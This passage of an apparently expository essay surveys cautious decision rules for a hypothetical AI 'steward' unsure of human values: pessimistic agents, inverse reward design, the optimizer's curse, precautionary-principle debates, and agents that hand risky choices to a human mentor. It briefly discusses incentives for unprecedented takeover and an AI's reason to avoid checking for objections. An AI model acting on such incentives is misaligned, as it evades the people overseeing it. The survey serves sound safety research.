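| 99.9999% | 10 | 0.00006% |

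In the table, even a very cautious steward needs only ten surveys before building, but this assumes that surveys err independently. Suppose the steward assigns a 1% probability to the hypothesis that residents treasure the wetland and tell every surveyor what they think he wants to hear. No number of favourable surveys can lower that 1%, so a steward with β at 99% would never build based on surveys alone.

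The rule also drops unlikely hypotheses without considering how bad the outcome would be if they were true. If building scored −5,000 under B, a steward with β at 95% would still build after two surveys. A steward that averaged over both hypotheses would get 0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 5,000 = −104 and leave the wetland alone. So a pessimistic agent can be less cautious than one that averages if its designers set β too low for the worst harm it could do.

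In Cohen and Hutter's version, the steward might also hand the choice to the mentor. On their scale from 0 to 1, leaving the wetland is worth 0.55, and building is worth 1 under A and 0 under B. If the steward is sure that the mentor would build, and the random margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the steward has about a 14% chance of handing over the choice at each step. The mentor would then build, which is irreversible, so the wetland's safety would depend on the mentor's judgement.

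### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Their main safety result concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the first draining of a protected wetland. With a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

the agent will never be the one to cause $E$ for the first time. Here $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model, and $c_E$ depends on the event.

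The proof uses a modified copy of the true world that is identical until $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero forever. Until then the two worlds predict the same observations, so no evidence can favour one over the other, and the copy keeps a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the true model's probability. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the copy in its set, causing $E$ has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or hands the choice to the mentor. A strict enough steward would therefore never be the first to drain a wetland, because surveys can eliminate hypothesis B but not the modified copy.

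The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it, because the agent's hypotheses include a doctored copy for every event that a program within certain limits on time and memory could recognise. The theorem also implies that the agent has less incentive to seek power, because its worst-case calculation gives an unprecedented takeover no value as a means to anything else.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In their example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

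These results all require the true world to be among the agent's models, and the exact calculation is impractical for any rich set of models. The performance results hold only in the limit, so they don't bound how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level. The safety result covers the agent's whole lifetime, but not catastrophes that the mentor causes.

### Treating written rewards as evidence

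A more practical method applies worst-case planning directly to rewards. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who tests a robot on maps of grass and dirt. She writes a reward function that sends the robot quickly to a target and keeps it off the grass. Her maps contain no lava, so she forgets to mention it.

The robot treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants, given the maps she had in mind. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot concludes that it doesn't know how she feels about lava. It might still cross lava if it maximised the average over possible reward functions, because that is the same as maximising the average reward function, which might give lava a neutral reward. Instead, the robot samples possible reward functions, scores each square of a path by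 the lowest reward that any of them gives it, and takes the path with the highest total.

In the experiments, 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. The cautious robot touched lava in substantially fewer runs than one that took Alice's rewards literally. It still avoided lava when it had only 50 numerical readings for each square and no label for the terrain. Every method did worse when Alice's rewards relied on a classifier trained without examples of lava, which could mistake a lava square for the target.

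Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. The wetland example gave "leave it alone" a score of 0 under both hypotheses. If the designers instead give "build" the 0 and keep the differences the same, leaving the wetland alone scores −100 under A and +120 under B. Its worst case is then −100, so the pessimistic steward builds. An agent that averages would make the same choice on both scales. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and comparing with typical behaviour on the training maps worked best. They thought this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and that the right choice would depend on the situation. A steward could also compare each option with the best one under each hypothesis, as in the test for when to stop learning. That comparison doesn't depend on where the zero is.

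Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one, and they recommend asking the designer follow-up questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) adds such questions. Its method plans either by the worst case or by the average reward minus a multiple of the variance. The variance measures how much the hypotheses disagree, even when they disagree only about how good a plan is. Suppose a plan is worth 10 under A and 200 under B, with the steward's original probabilities. Its average is 86 and its variance is 8,664, so a steward that subtracts one hundredth of the variance would score it slightly below zero and reject it, even though it is better than doing nothing under both hypotheses. The worst-case rule would score the plan at 10 and accept it.

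### The optimizer's curse

Even an agent with no special rule for caution has reason to distrust the plan that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average, because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to contain a large error in its favour.

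*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the standard illustration, in which every option is truly worth 0 and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates averages about 0.85, and the highest of thirty averages about 2. This overestimate shrinks when some options really are better. Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the gap between neighboring values equals one standard deviation of the errors, the average disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

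A superintelligent steward could compare far more plans. If it considered a million plans that were all worth 0, and its errors in estimating their worth were independent with a standard deviation of 10, the plan that looked best would seem to be worth nearly 50. Similar plans share errors, which reduces the effect, but the steward is also likely to make its largest mistakes about values on plans unlike anything in its evidence.

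The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. If the prior has mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the estimate $V$ has an error variance of $\sigma^2$, then with normal distributions the corrected estimate is

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\tau^2 V + \sigma^2 m}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The correction moves a noisy estimate a long way towards the prior mean and a precise one hardly at all. If all estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, it lowers expectations without changing which option looks best. When the noise differs, it can change which option looks best. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* described ten boxes of coins, one with a reliable label of 50 and nine with labels that could be off by almost 20. The highest of the nine labels was 60, but all nine boxes held 45 coins.

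Other readers asked where the prior would come from. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical model, which can estimate the prior from the whole group of options. A steward can estimate a prior this way for kinds of plans that people have often tried, but not for a plan without precedent.

The steward also mustn't judge a plan only by the model it used to find it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) studies the over-optimistic estimates that result when the same fitted model is used to choose a policy and to evaluate it. Asking residents about the chosen plan would provide a separate estimate, as long as the steward didn't choose the plan for how favorably they would respond to it.

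### Caution from the prior alone

With the right prior, the same correction could make an ordinary learner cautious without a worst-case rule. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues that side effects are probably bad on average, because they disturb a status quo that may reflect what people want. Suppose a steward has learned that large changes to places people have shaped are worth −40 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and then finds a plan it estimates is worth +50. If that estimate has a standard error of 30, the corrected value is about −12 and the steward rejects the plan. If the standard error is 10, the corrected value is 32 and it goes ahead. Unlike the pessimistic agent, it can act without precedent once its estimate is precise enough.

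Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed an algorithm that infers people's preferences from the present state of the world. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room, for example, is evidence that the people there have been walking around it. The algorithm estimates how likely a person with each candidate reward function would be to leave the world in its present state, and looks for the function that makes this state most likely.

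In small simulated rooms, a robot using this method reached a door without breaking a vase that its instructions didn't mention. In another test, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that the person wanted the train to run and used the other battery to keep it going. An agent penalized for losing possibilities treated using the battery as a side effect, and let the train stop when its instructions mentioned only the door. But Shah and colleagues also report that the method failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken. Its survival was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it, while the penalized agent left it intact.

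The method also assumes that the robot knows how its world works and which features matter. The far-away vase is a serious problem for the steward. The survival of a wetland that residents could have drained at any time in the past century is good evidence that they value it, but the survival of a remote wetland that only the steward can reach is not. The status quo also includes poverty and disease, which people would have changed if they could. After the steward has governed for decades, the region will reflect the steward's choices as well as the residents'.

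### Strict enough to be safe

The main objection to pessimistic agents is that a setting strict enough to be safe may make them useless. Suppose the agent in Cohen and Hutter's bound initially gives the true world-model a probability of 1% and the doctored copy a thousandth of that. To keep the chance of causing the event below 1%, β has to be at least 99.99999%. A long period in which the mentor makes every decision could raise the true model's probability to 50%, but β would still have to be at least 99.9995%. More complicated events generally need stricter settings.

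An agent that strict also takes seriously the hypothesis that all reward will end at noon tomorrow. No action can avoid that outcome if the hypothesis is true, so at noon every option has a worst case of zero and the mentor has to choose. The agent drops the hypothesis once rewards continue, but it may have many others like it. It treats good events the same way as bad ones, so the mentor would have to decide on a new vaccine just as on a new weapon.

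Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent could still outperform people. A 99% pessimistic agent should be able to exploit any pattern that is at least 99% likely to be real, and they think people overlook such patterns very often. But fewer patterns are certain enough for a 99.99999% pessimistic agent to exploit. The bound may be loose, and an agent with a much lower β might be safe in practice, though the theorem would then give no useful assurance. Cohen and Hutter also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

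A more forgiving rule wouldn't solve the problem of the true world being missing from the agent's list. Infra-Bayesianism, a more recent theory, addresses this by letting each hypothesis specify only some features of the world and assuming the worst about the rest. The agent no longer needs one exactly correct model, but it still needs a hypothesis that is true in everything it specifies. The steward would be cautious under a hypothesis that leaves open how the residents feel about the wetland, but not under one that wrongly specifies that they don't care.

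## The precautionary principle and its critics

Governments faced the steward's problem before anyone posed it for machines. Regulators often have to decide whether to allow a new chemical or crop before the science is complete, and some of the damage it might do could be permanent. The precautionary principle, a family of rules for such decisions, has appeared in international treaties since the 1980s. Some versions closely resemble the pessimistic agent's rule, and critics have spent decades looking for faults in them.

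### Weak and strong versions

A much-quoted version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, governments may not put off cost-effective protective measures on the ground that the science is not yet certain.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread conference wanted regulators to take precautions against any activity that threatened health or the environment, even where science had not fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity.

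Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes weak versions of the principle, on which uncertainty is no excuse for failing to take precautions, from strong versions, on which uncertainty is itself a reason to take them. Under a weak version, the wetland steward can't dismiss hypothesis B (that people treasure the wetland) just because the evidence for it is incomplete, but it may still build the solar farm after weighing everything. Under a strong version, it has to leave the wetland alone until it can show, to some standard, that building would do no serious harm.

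That standard need not be absolute proof, though critics often assume it must be. Who bears the burden of proof also affects what people find out. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to investigate, while one that may sell it until someone proves harm may prefer not to know. An AI allowed to do anything nobody had objected to would have a similar reason not to ask whether anyone objects.

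### Precautions that carry their own risks

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought no reasonable person could object to weak versions of the precautionary principle. In *Precautions & nature*, he criticized the strong versions as incoherent. Regulation creates risks too, so a principle that rules out every risky step also rules out the regulation it demands, "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". He thought the strong principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the rest.

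The steward can easily get stuck in this way because it can't rule out harm from any of its options. If it builds, it may destroy something people treasure. If it doesn't, power cuts may close a hospital. If it spends another year on surveys, the power cuts may come during that year.

Even people who agree to be cautious can reach opposite decisions. In an example from Sven Ove Hansson, a lake is dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Scientists disagree about whether the lake will survive only with the iron, recover without it, or die either way. Suppose the death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to animals −5. Adding the iron could lead to −17 if the lake dies anyway, while doing nothing can lead to −12 at worst, so someone who wants the best worst case does nothing. Someone who wants to minimise the largest possible regret adds the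 iron, because that can turn out at most 5 worse than the best choice, while doing nothing can turn out 7 worse. Hansson regards avoiding the worst outcome as the truly precautionary choice. Chisholm and Clarke prefer the regret rule because it gives some weight to benefits that precaution gives up.

### Peterson's proof

Sunstein's objection is informal, and a defender can answer that some risks are bigger than others. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, tried to rule out that answer with a proof. In his framework, a decision-maker can compare likelihoods without assigning them numbers, and some outcomes count as "fatal". He stated a version of the principle so weak that he thought no supporter could reject it. Under this version, if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the decision-maker should choose the other, provided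 that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.

Peterson argued that the principle conflicts with a requirement he called Archimedean, that likelihood and desirability can be traded against each other to some extent. Suppose the steward counts the loss of the wetland as fatal and has two plans for draining the fields next to it. One has a 1% chance of killing the wetland and a 50% chance of a good harvest. The other has a 2% chance of killing it and a 90% chance of a good harvest. If a doubled risk counts as "sufficiently more likely", the principle forbids the second plan. But a steward that accepts trade-offs must accept the riskier plan in some choice of this kind, so it can't follow both the principle and the Archimedean requirement.

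Peterson's proof also assumed that the decision-maker can rank all its options. Supporters of precaution objected that people often can't, because some values have no common measure. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, showed that the conflict arises even without that assumption. A single pair of options like the two drainage plans is enough to produce it, even if the decision-maker can't compare most other things.

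Another of Peterson's theorems concerns a version of the principle on which two acts are equally good if they have equal chances of a fatal outcome. If both drainage plans had a 1% chance of killing the wetland, this version would treat them as equal despite their different harvests. A defender can easily avoid this result by letting ordinary benefits break ties.

The main theorem is harder to avoid. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects the Archimedean requirement, because calling an outcome fatal means that no ordinary benefit can make up for it. This position is consistent, but it would require the steward to turn down a plan that cured thousands of people if the plan raised the risk to the wetland from 1% to 2%. Few people would accept this for a wetland, though many might for human extinction, so how acceptable the position is depends heavily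 on which outcomes the designers count as fatal. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved similar results and remarked that how people interpret them will depend on their prior commitments.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's framework needs a list of the possible outcomes, while many writers think precaution matters most when nobody can supply one. Stewart replies that the list can be provisional and vague, and that he can't see how the principle could apply without one.

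### When the worst case should decide

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, defended a worst-case rule by limiting where it applies. The need for limits is easy to see. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 depending on the circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. The worst-case rule picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner set four conditions, drawing on criteria that the political philosopher John Rawls had suggested, and they fit the wetland steward unevenly:

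| Gardiner's condition | Does it hold for the steward? |
|---|---|
| Probabilities are unknown or very insecure | Yes, where no evidence separates the accounts of value. No, where surveys are reliable. |
| People care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees | Not while the region lacks power or medicine. More nearly so once it has them. |
| The options that the rule rejects could have unacceptable results | Yes under hypothesis B, no under hypothesis A (people want cheap power). |
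| The threats are realistic | It depends on which accounts of value count as realistic. |

Gardiner thought that disputes about climate policy are about whether the rule's conditions hold, for example which outcomes are unacceptable, rather than about the rule itself. This helps a regulator, since the public can debate what is unacceptable. It helps the steward less, because two of the conditions are claims about what people value. The steward would have to use its provisional values to decide whether to apply a rule meant to protect people from mistakes in those values. The designers could require the conditions to hold under every hypothesis the steward takes seriously before the rule applies. But under hypothesis A the gain from the solar farm matters a lot, so the rule wouldn't apply to the wetland.

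Supporters agree most on the requirement of realism. According to Hopster, all scholars working on the principle seem to accept that far-fetched threats don't justify precaution. David Resnik, another defender, suggested judging a threat's plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy, coherence and simplicity. Simplicity is little help with values, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an account on which people always act against their own wishes can be about as simple as the sensible one. Precedent is more useful, since many people have treasured wetlands and hardly anyone has wanted their own plans to fail. The steward could count an account of value as realistic if some people hold it after thinking it over, although this would leave out things people haven't yet considered but would come to value.

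*There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's whole approach. It argues that no single rule captures precaution and that a few practices from navigation do better.

### Fitting the precaution to the threat

Daniel Steel answers Sunstein by keeping the general principle but adjusting its parts to each case. Each version of the principle names a kind of harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution. A version must be consistent, so it can't also forbid the precaution it calls for. It must also be efficient, so regulators choose the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. To build a version, regulators first decide what level of safety they want, then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that doesn't make the principle contradict itself.

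Suppose the steward wants to avoid permanently destroying anything that many residents treasure. If the mere possibility of such a loss rules out an option, the steward can't build solar panels on the wetland, because residents may treasure it. The steward can't leave the wetland alone either, because without cheap power the town might empty, and residents may treasure the town. The steward therefore requires actual evidence of a threat. If surveys and petitions support the threat to the wetland and nothing supports the threat to the town, only building on the wetland is ruled out. Putting the panels on the old car park is then a more efficient precaution than giving up solar power altogether.

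Steel's method works here because the evidence for the two threats differs. It fails when two accounts of value fit the evidence equally well, as the Reeds and Hay functions did. Suppose the sluice gate is about to collapse and the steward must send the river permanently to either the reed beds or the meadows. Each choice is a disaster under one of the two functions. Raising the standard of evidence would dismiss both threats or neither, so the method would not determine which way to send the water.

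### Ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, restrict the principle much more sharply. They would apply it only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, a state from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler has lost everything and can no longer play. They would leave harm that is local and limited in size to cost-benefit analysis, even when it is severe.

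Their main argument is that a small risk of ruin becomes a large one if it is taken repeatedly. A one in ten thousand chance of ruin looks tolerable once, but if it is taken 10,000 times, the probability of ruin is about 63%, and after 50,000 times it is about 99%. Anyone who accepts such a risk once has the same reason to accept the next one.

The argument assumes that the risk of each step doesn't shrink quickly. If the first step carries a 1% risk and each later step carries half the risk of the one before, the total stays below 2% however many steps there are. A superintelligence that learned enough between irreversible actions might reduce its risk this quickly. But it couldn't assume so, because each new power also takes it further from anything it has evidence about.

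Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. Taken literally, this brings back Sunstein's problem. If waiting also carries some chance of ruin, such as from a pandemic, then both options are infinitely bad and the calculation can't be used to choose between them. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, on the ground that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, but a superintelligence has no such record. A more usable rule would be to choose the option with the lowest total probability of ruin, and this rule sometimes favours acting.

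On Taleb and colleagues' account, losing one wetland is a local harm that can be weighed against the benefits in the ordinary way. But if one AI governs many regions with one account of human values, a single error could destroy all their wetlands at once. Taleb and colleagues make this point about farming, where one disease can kill a whole field of identical plants, as in the Irish potato famine. They recommend spreading exposure across unrelated sources of risk. For the AI, that would mean letting regions follow different policies, so that no single mistake about values affects them all.

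### Ozone and modified crops

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the safe choice when manufacturers introduced them as refrigerants around 1930, because they do not burn or poison people. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, suggested that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, while scientists were still working out what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Later research confirmed the link to CFCs, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

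Precaution had drawbacks even in the case of CFCs. Industry had to develop substitutes, and some of the most widely used turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, the kind of side effect Sunstein had in mind. Boyer-Kassem reports that Stirling and Gee use CFCs as an example of ignorance, where nobody has identified the possible harm. No version of the principle that requires a realistic threat would have stopped CFCs in 1930. The principle was useful only after somebody had thought of the mechanism, and then it brought action forward by several years.

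Genetically modified crops are harder to judge. Taleb and colleagues apply the principle to them but not to small-scale nuclear power, because damage from a few reactors stays local, while modified plants can breed with wild ones and spread irreversibly. In 2014, almost 90% of American corn was genetically modified. Taleb and colleagues argue that scientists can establish whether a harm would spread without knowing what the harm would be, but this doesn't show whether the crops cause any harm.

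European Union law calls precaution a "principle", while the Rio text uses the milder "approach". *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* cites researchers who think such confusions of terms led to overly stringent biosafety rules. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice applied the rules for modified organisms to newer gene-editing methods. *European Court of Justice ruling regarding new genetic engineering methods scientifically justified* defended the ruling, arguing that waiting for conclusive proof may allow irreparable damage.

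The losses from this policy are mostly crops that nobody bred or planted, so they are hard to count, and its benefits are equally hard to see. Americans have eaten food from modified crops since the 1990s without clear evidence of harm to their health, but Taleb and colleagues argue that a good record can't rule out ruin. Measurements settled the ozone dispute within about fifteen years, whereas both sides of the crop dispute can cite the same uneventful history as support.

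Steel looked at the historical record more broadly and found that slow responses to emerging threats had often led to serious and lasting harm. Many supposed cases of excessive precaution had involved no regulation at all, or mild and reversible measures such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This is decent evidence that regulators have usually erred towards delay. It is less relevant to an AI whose restraint would extend to everything it might do, because that would sacrifice far more than a warning label does.

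### From uncertain facts to uncertain values

The case for preserving options carries over well, since option value depends on irreversibility and the prospect of learning, whatever the learning is about. So does the idea that whoever proposes a permanent change should have to justify it. But in the disputes over ozone and the dying lake, people agreed on which outcomes were bad and disagreed about what would cause them. An AI unsure of its values may face an event that is a catastrophe on one account of what people value and a gain on another.

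This removes one advantage of worst-case rules. When only the facts are uncertain, a regulator can apply such a rule by ranking the outcomes from best to worst, without assigning them numbers. But the steward has to decide whether losing the wetland under B is worse than going without the solar farm under A, and neither hypothesis contains the answer. Resnik described a related difficulty, which he called axiological uncertainty, in which regulators may not know whether to count dollars, lives or species, or how to compare them.

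Peterson's own fallback was to treat precaution as a rule for belief. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* explains that decision-makers would prefer false alarms to missed dangers and would consider every expert's view. A value learner does well to consider every view, but not to lean towards alarm. Suppose the steward gives hypothesis A its usual 60% and commissions the survey that is right 80% of the time. If the survey favours A, the steward treats it as 80% accurate, but if it favours B, the steward treats it as 90% accurate. Before seeing any result, the steward can predict that its probability for A will fall to about 54% on average. Learning is no longer sure to help an agent that can foresee its own beliefs drifting in one direction. The agent does better to update its beliefs without this bias and be cautious when choosing how to act.

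Stewart discusses a way to do that, building on the work of the philosopher Isaac Levi. The agent keeps a range of permissible probabilities and values, discards any option that isn't best under at least one combination of them, and then applies a cautious rule to the options that remain. If the steward's probability for A could reasonably be anything from 50% to 65%, building and leaving are each best somewhere in the range, so the steward applies the cautious rule and leaves the wetland alone. If the range runs from 60% to 80%, building is best throughout, so the steward builds and the cautious rule plays no part.

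Buchak's alternative to the strong principle takes the downsides of precaution into account at every step. In her theory, people may reasonably differ in how much weight they give to worse outcomes. One cautious weighting replaces the probability of the better result with its square. The steward would then build only if it gave A a probability above about 74%, compared with 54.5% if it weighted outcomes by their probabilities. If the outcome under B were −5,000, the cautious threshold would rise to about 99%.

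She adds that anyone choosing for another person without knowing his attitude to risk should presume that he is as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This principle suits the steward better than anything in the Rio text, because it directly addresses ignorance about other people's attitudes to risk. It doesn't specify what those people value, and someone still has to judge how much caution is reasonable.

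### Precaution in arguments about AI

*Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty* applies the precautionary principle to genomics that relies on machine learning. It presents the principle as a general guide that favours human health when there is doubt, rather than a rule that can settle the decision by itself, which is close to the weak version. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 took a much stronger position, without naming the principle. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, along with strong public support. As at Wingspread, the burden of proof is on those who want to proceed.

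The investor Marc Andreessen listed the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Stewart uses AI as an example of how hard it is to foresee consequences. Slowing research might help prevent extinction, or it might delay improvements to millions of lives, which is Sunstein's objection again.

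## Agents that hand risky decisions to a human mentor

A cautious steward still needs a way to find out which untried actions are disastrous. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever. It can't tell which is which without trying one, and then it can't go back.

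*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a similar example. In one world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action *b* even once puts the agent in a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the two actions swap roles. If the agent starts with *a* with probability $p$, its expected loss over $T$ steps is about $(1-p)T$ in the first world and $pT$ in the second, so in at least one of them it loses at least half of the possible reward on average. The state with 0 reward is a trap, meaning a state from which the agent can never recover the value it has lost.

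Most theorems about trial and error assume that there are no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from, or that somebody resets the world after each attempt. Others guarantee only that the agent does well given its current state, so an agent that is already trapped counts as a success if it could do no better from there. Kosoy notes that algorithms built for such guarantees explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter.

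An agent can do better only if it knows something about an action before trying it. People often have that knowledge but can't write it down, so Kosoy's agent can hand decisions to a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent can.

### Learning what is safe from a mentor's choices

When Kosoy's agent hands over a step, the mentor acts in its place, and the agent sees the mentor's action and its result. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each hypothesis describes how the world works and how the mentor would behave in it.

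The agent divides time into stretches. At the start of each stretch, it picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action only if every hypothesis it still holds gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in that situation. Otherwise, it hands the step to the mentor. It then updates its probabilities and discards any hypothesis that has fallen below a set threshold.

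The check relies on the mentor meeting two conditions in every situation. He must never take an action that destroys long-run value, so anything he might do is safe. He must also take a long-run best action with a probability above some fixed $\epsilon$, so an agent that keeps handing decisions over will eventually see it. Kosoy calls such a mentor "sane".

Suppose the steward runs the pumps over an aquifer and thinks it equally likely that hard pumping is harmless or that it would draw in sea water and ruin the aquifer for good. If hard pumping is harmless, it is the best choice, and the mentor would order it at least 10% of the time. If it is ruinous, he never would. The steward therefore hands over the decision whenever it would like to pump hard. If the mentor pumps hard even once, the steward knows that doing so is safe. If he declines 28 times, the probability that hard pumping is harmless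 falls just below 5%. A steward with a 5% threshold then drops that hypothesis and pumps gently without asking again. (If hard pumping is in fact harmless, there is still about a 5% chance that the mentor declines 28 times and the steward gives it up for good.)

Kosoy's guarantee depends on the agent's planning horizon $h$, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to it. The agent's regret, meaning the reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows no faster than $h^{3/4}$, and the number of handovers to the mentor grows no faster than about $h^{1/4}$. For a horizon of a million steps, ignoring constants, these bounds are about 32,000 steps' worth of reward and 32 handovers.

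However, the regret bound has large constants, including a worst-case factor of $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this factor is 1,000, so the bound exceeds the total available reward until the horizon passes about a trillion steps. The proof also covers only worlds with finitely many situations and actions. The threshold for discarding hypotheses shrinks roughly as $h^{-1/4}$. For a million steps this is about 3%, ignoring constants, so the steward would ignore a 2% chance that a plan was a trap.

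### When only the mentor knows the reward

In the 2019 paper, the agent knows the reward function and is unsure only about how the world works. In Kosoy's earlier post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, only the mentor knows the reward function, which is closer to the steward's position. In her example, the agent has three actions and doesn't know which one leads to a trap, which gives no reward and which gives a reward of 1. The mentor avoids the trap but chooses the rewarding action only slightly more often than the useless one, so he gets about half the available reward. The agent lets the mentor act for a while, counts which action he takes most often, and takes that action from then on. It gets nearly all the available reward this way.

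With a horizon of $t$ steps, this takes on the order of $t^{2/3}$ handovers, or about 10,000 for a million steps. In the example, the mentor's chance of choosing the trap must shrink faster than $e^{-t^{2/3}}$ as the horizon grows, which for a million steps suggests something like $e^{-10{,}000}$. One reader asked how the agent could be safe if the mentor might choose the trap. Kosoy replied that the guarantee concerns a series of agents and mentors with longer and longer horizons, and that the chance of a trap approaches zero along the series. No single agent in the series is certain to avoid traps.

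### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), an agent sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. The method doesn't use a list of hypotheses about the world. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, at that step. The product of these chances over all steps is the probability that the agent never causes a catastrophe. The agent never observes these chances, since in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

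They first prove that asking the mentor only rarely doesn't work in general. Suppose situations are points on a line, which is divided into 10,000 short sections. Within each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe, which averages 1 in 40,000. The safe action differs unpredictably from section to section, but the mentor always knows it. An agent that lives through a million steps and asks 1,000 times learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess on about 900,000 steps, and it guesses wrong on about half of them. The agent has about one chance in 77,000 of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

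This happens because the example puts no limit on how intricate the mentor's judgement can be. If what residents would accept varied this unpredictably from field to field, the steward would have to ask about nearly every field. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are cheap. (The technical condition limits how many situations the policies in the class can label in every possible combination.)

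They also assume local generalization, which means that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

$$\big|\,\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\big| \le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

for some constant $L$. For example, suppose the mentor opened a sluice when the river stood at 2.00 metres, and it now stands at 2.01. If $L$ is 0.1 per metre, opening the sluice again adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, compared with whatever the mentor would do now.

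In the algorithm, an ordinary learning program predicts what the mentor would do, and the agent occasionally asks the mentor at random times to give the program fresh examples. The agent follows a prediction only if it has already asked the mentor in a situation within a set distance of the current one, and the mentor took the predicted action there. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The learning program keeps the number of mistakes small, and the familiarity check limits the harm from each one.

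### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could avoid catastrophe by achieving nothing, but a steward also has to be useful. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues start the agent and the mentor in the same situation, let each follow its own path for $T$ steps, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret grows with every later step.

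The proof counts ending up somewhere the mentor would not have gone as a catastrophe. If the total chance of this is $x$, the agent loses at most about $xT$ in reward. The same algorithm therefore works unchanged. It never observes the chances of catastrophe, so its safety guarantee holds for any chances that satisfy the assumptions, including those used in the proof. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for worlds with irreversible changes and an unlimited number of situations.

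The theorem gives the same growth rate for the regret and the number of questions. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, both grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The exponent is below 1, so the average regret per step and the rate of asking both fall to zero as $T$ grows. But they fall very slowly when $n$ is large:

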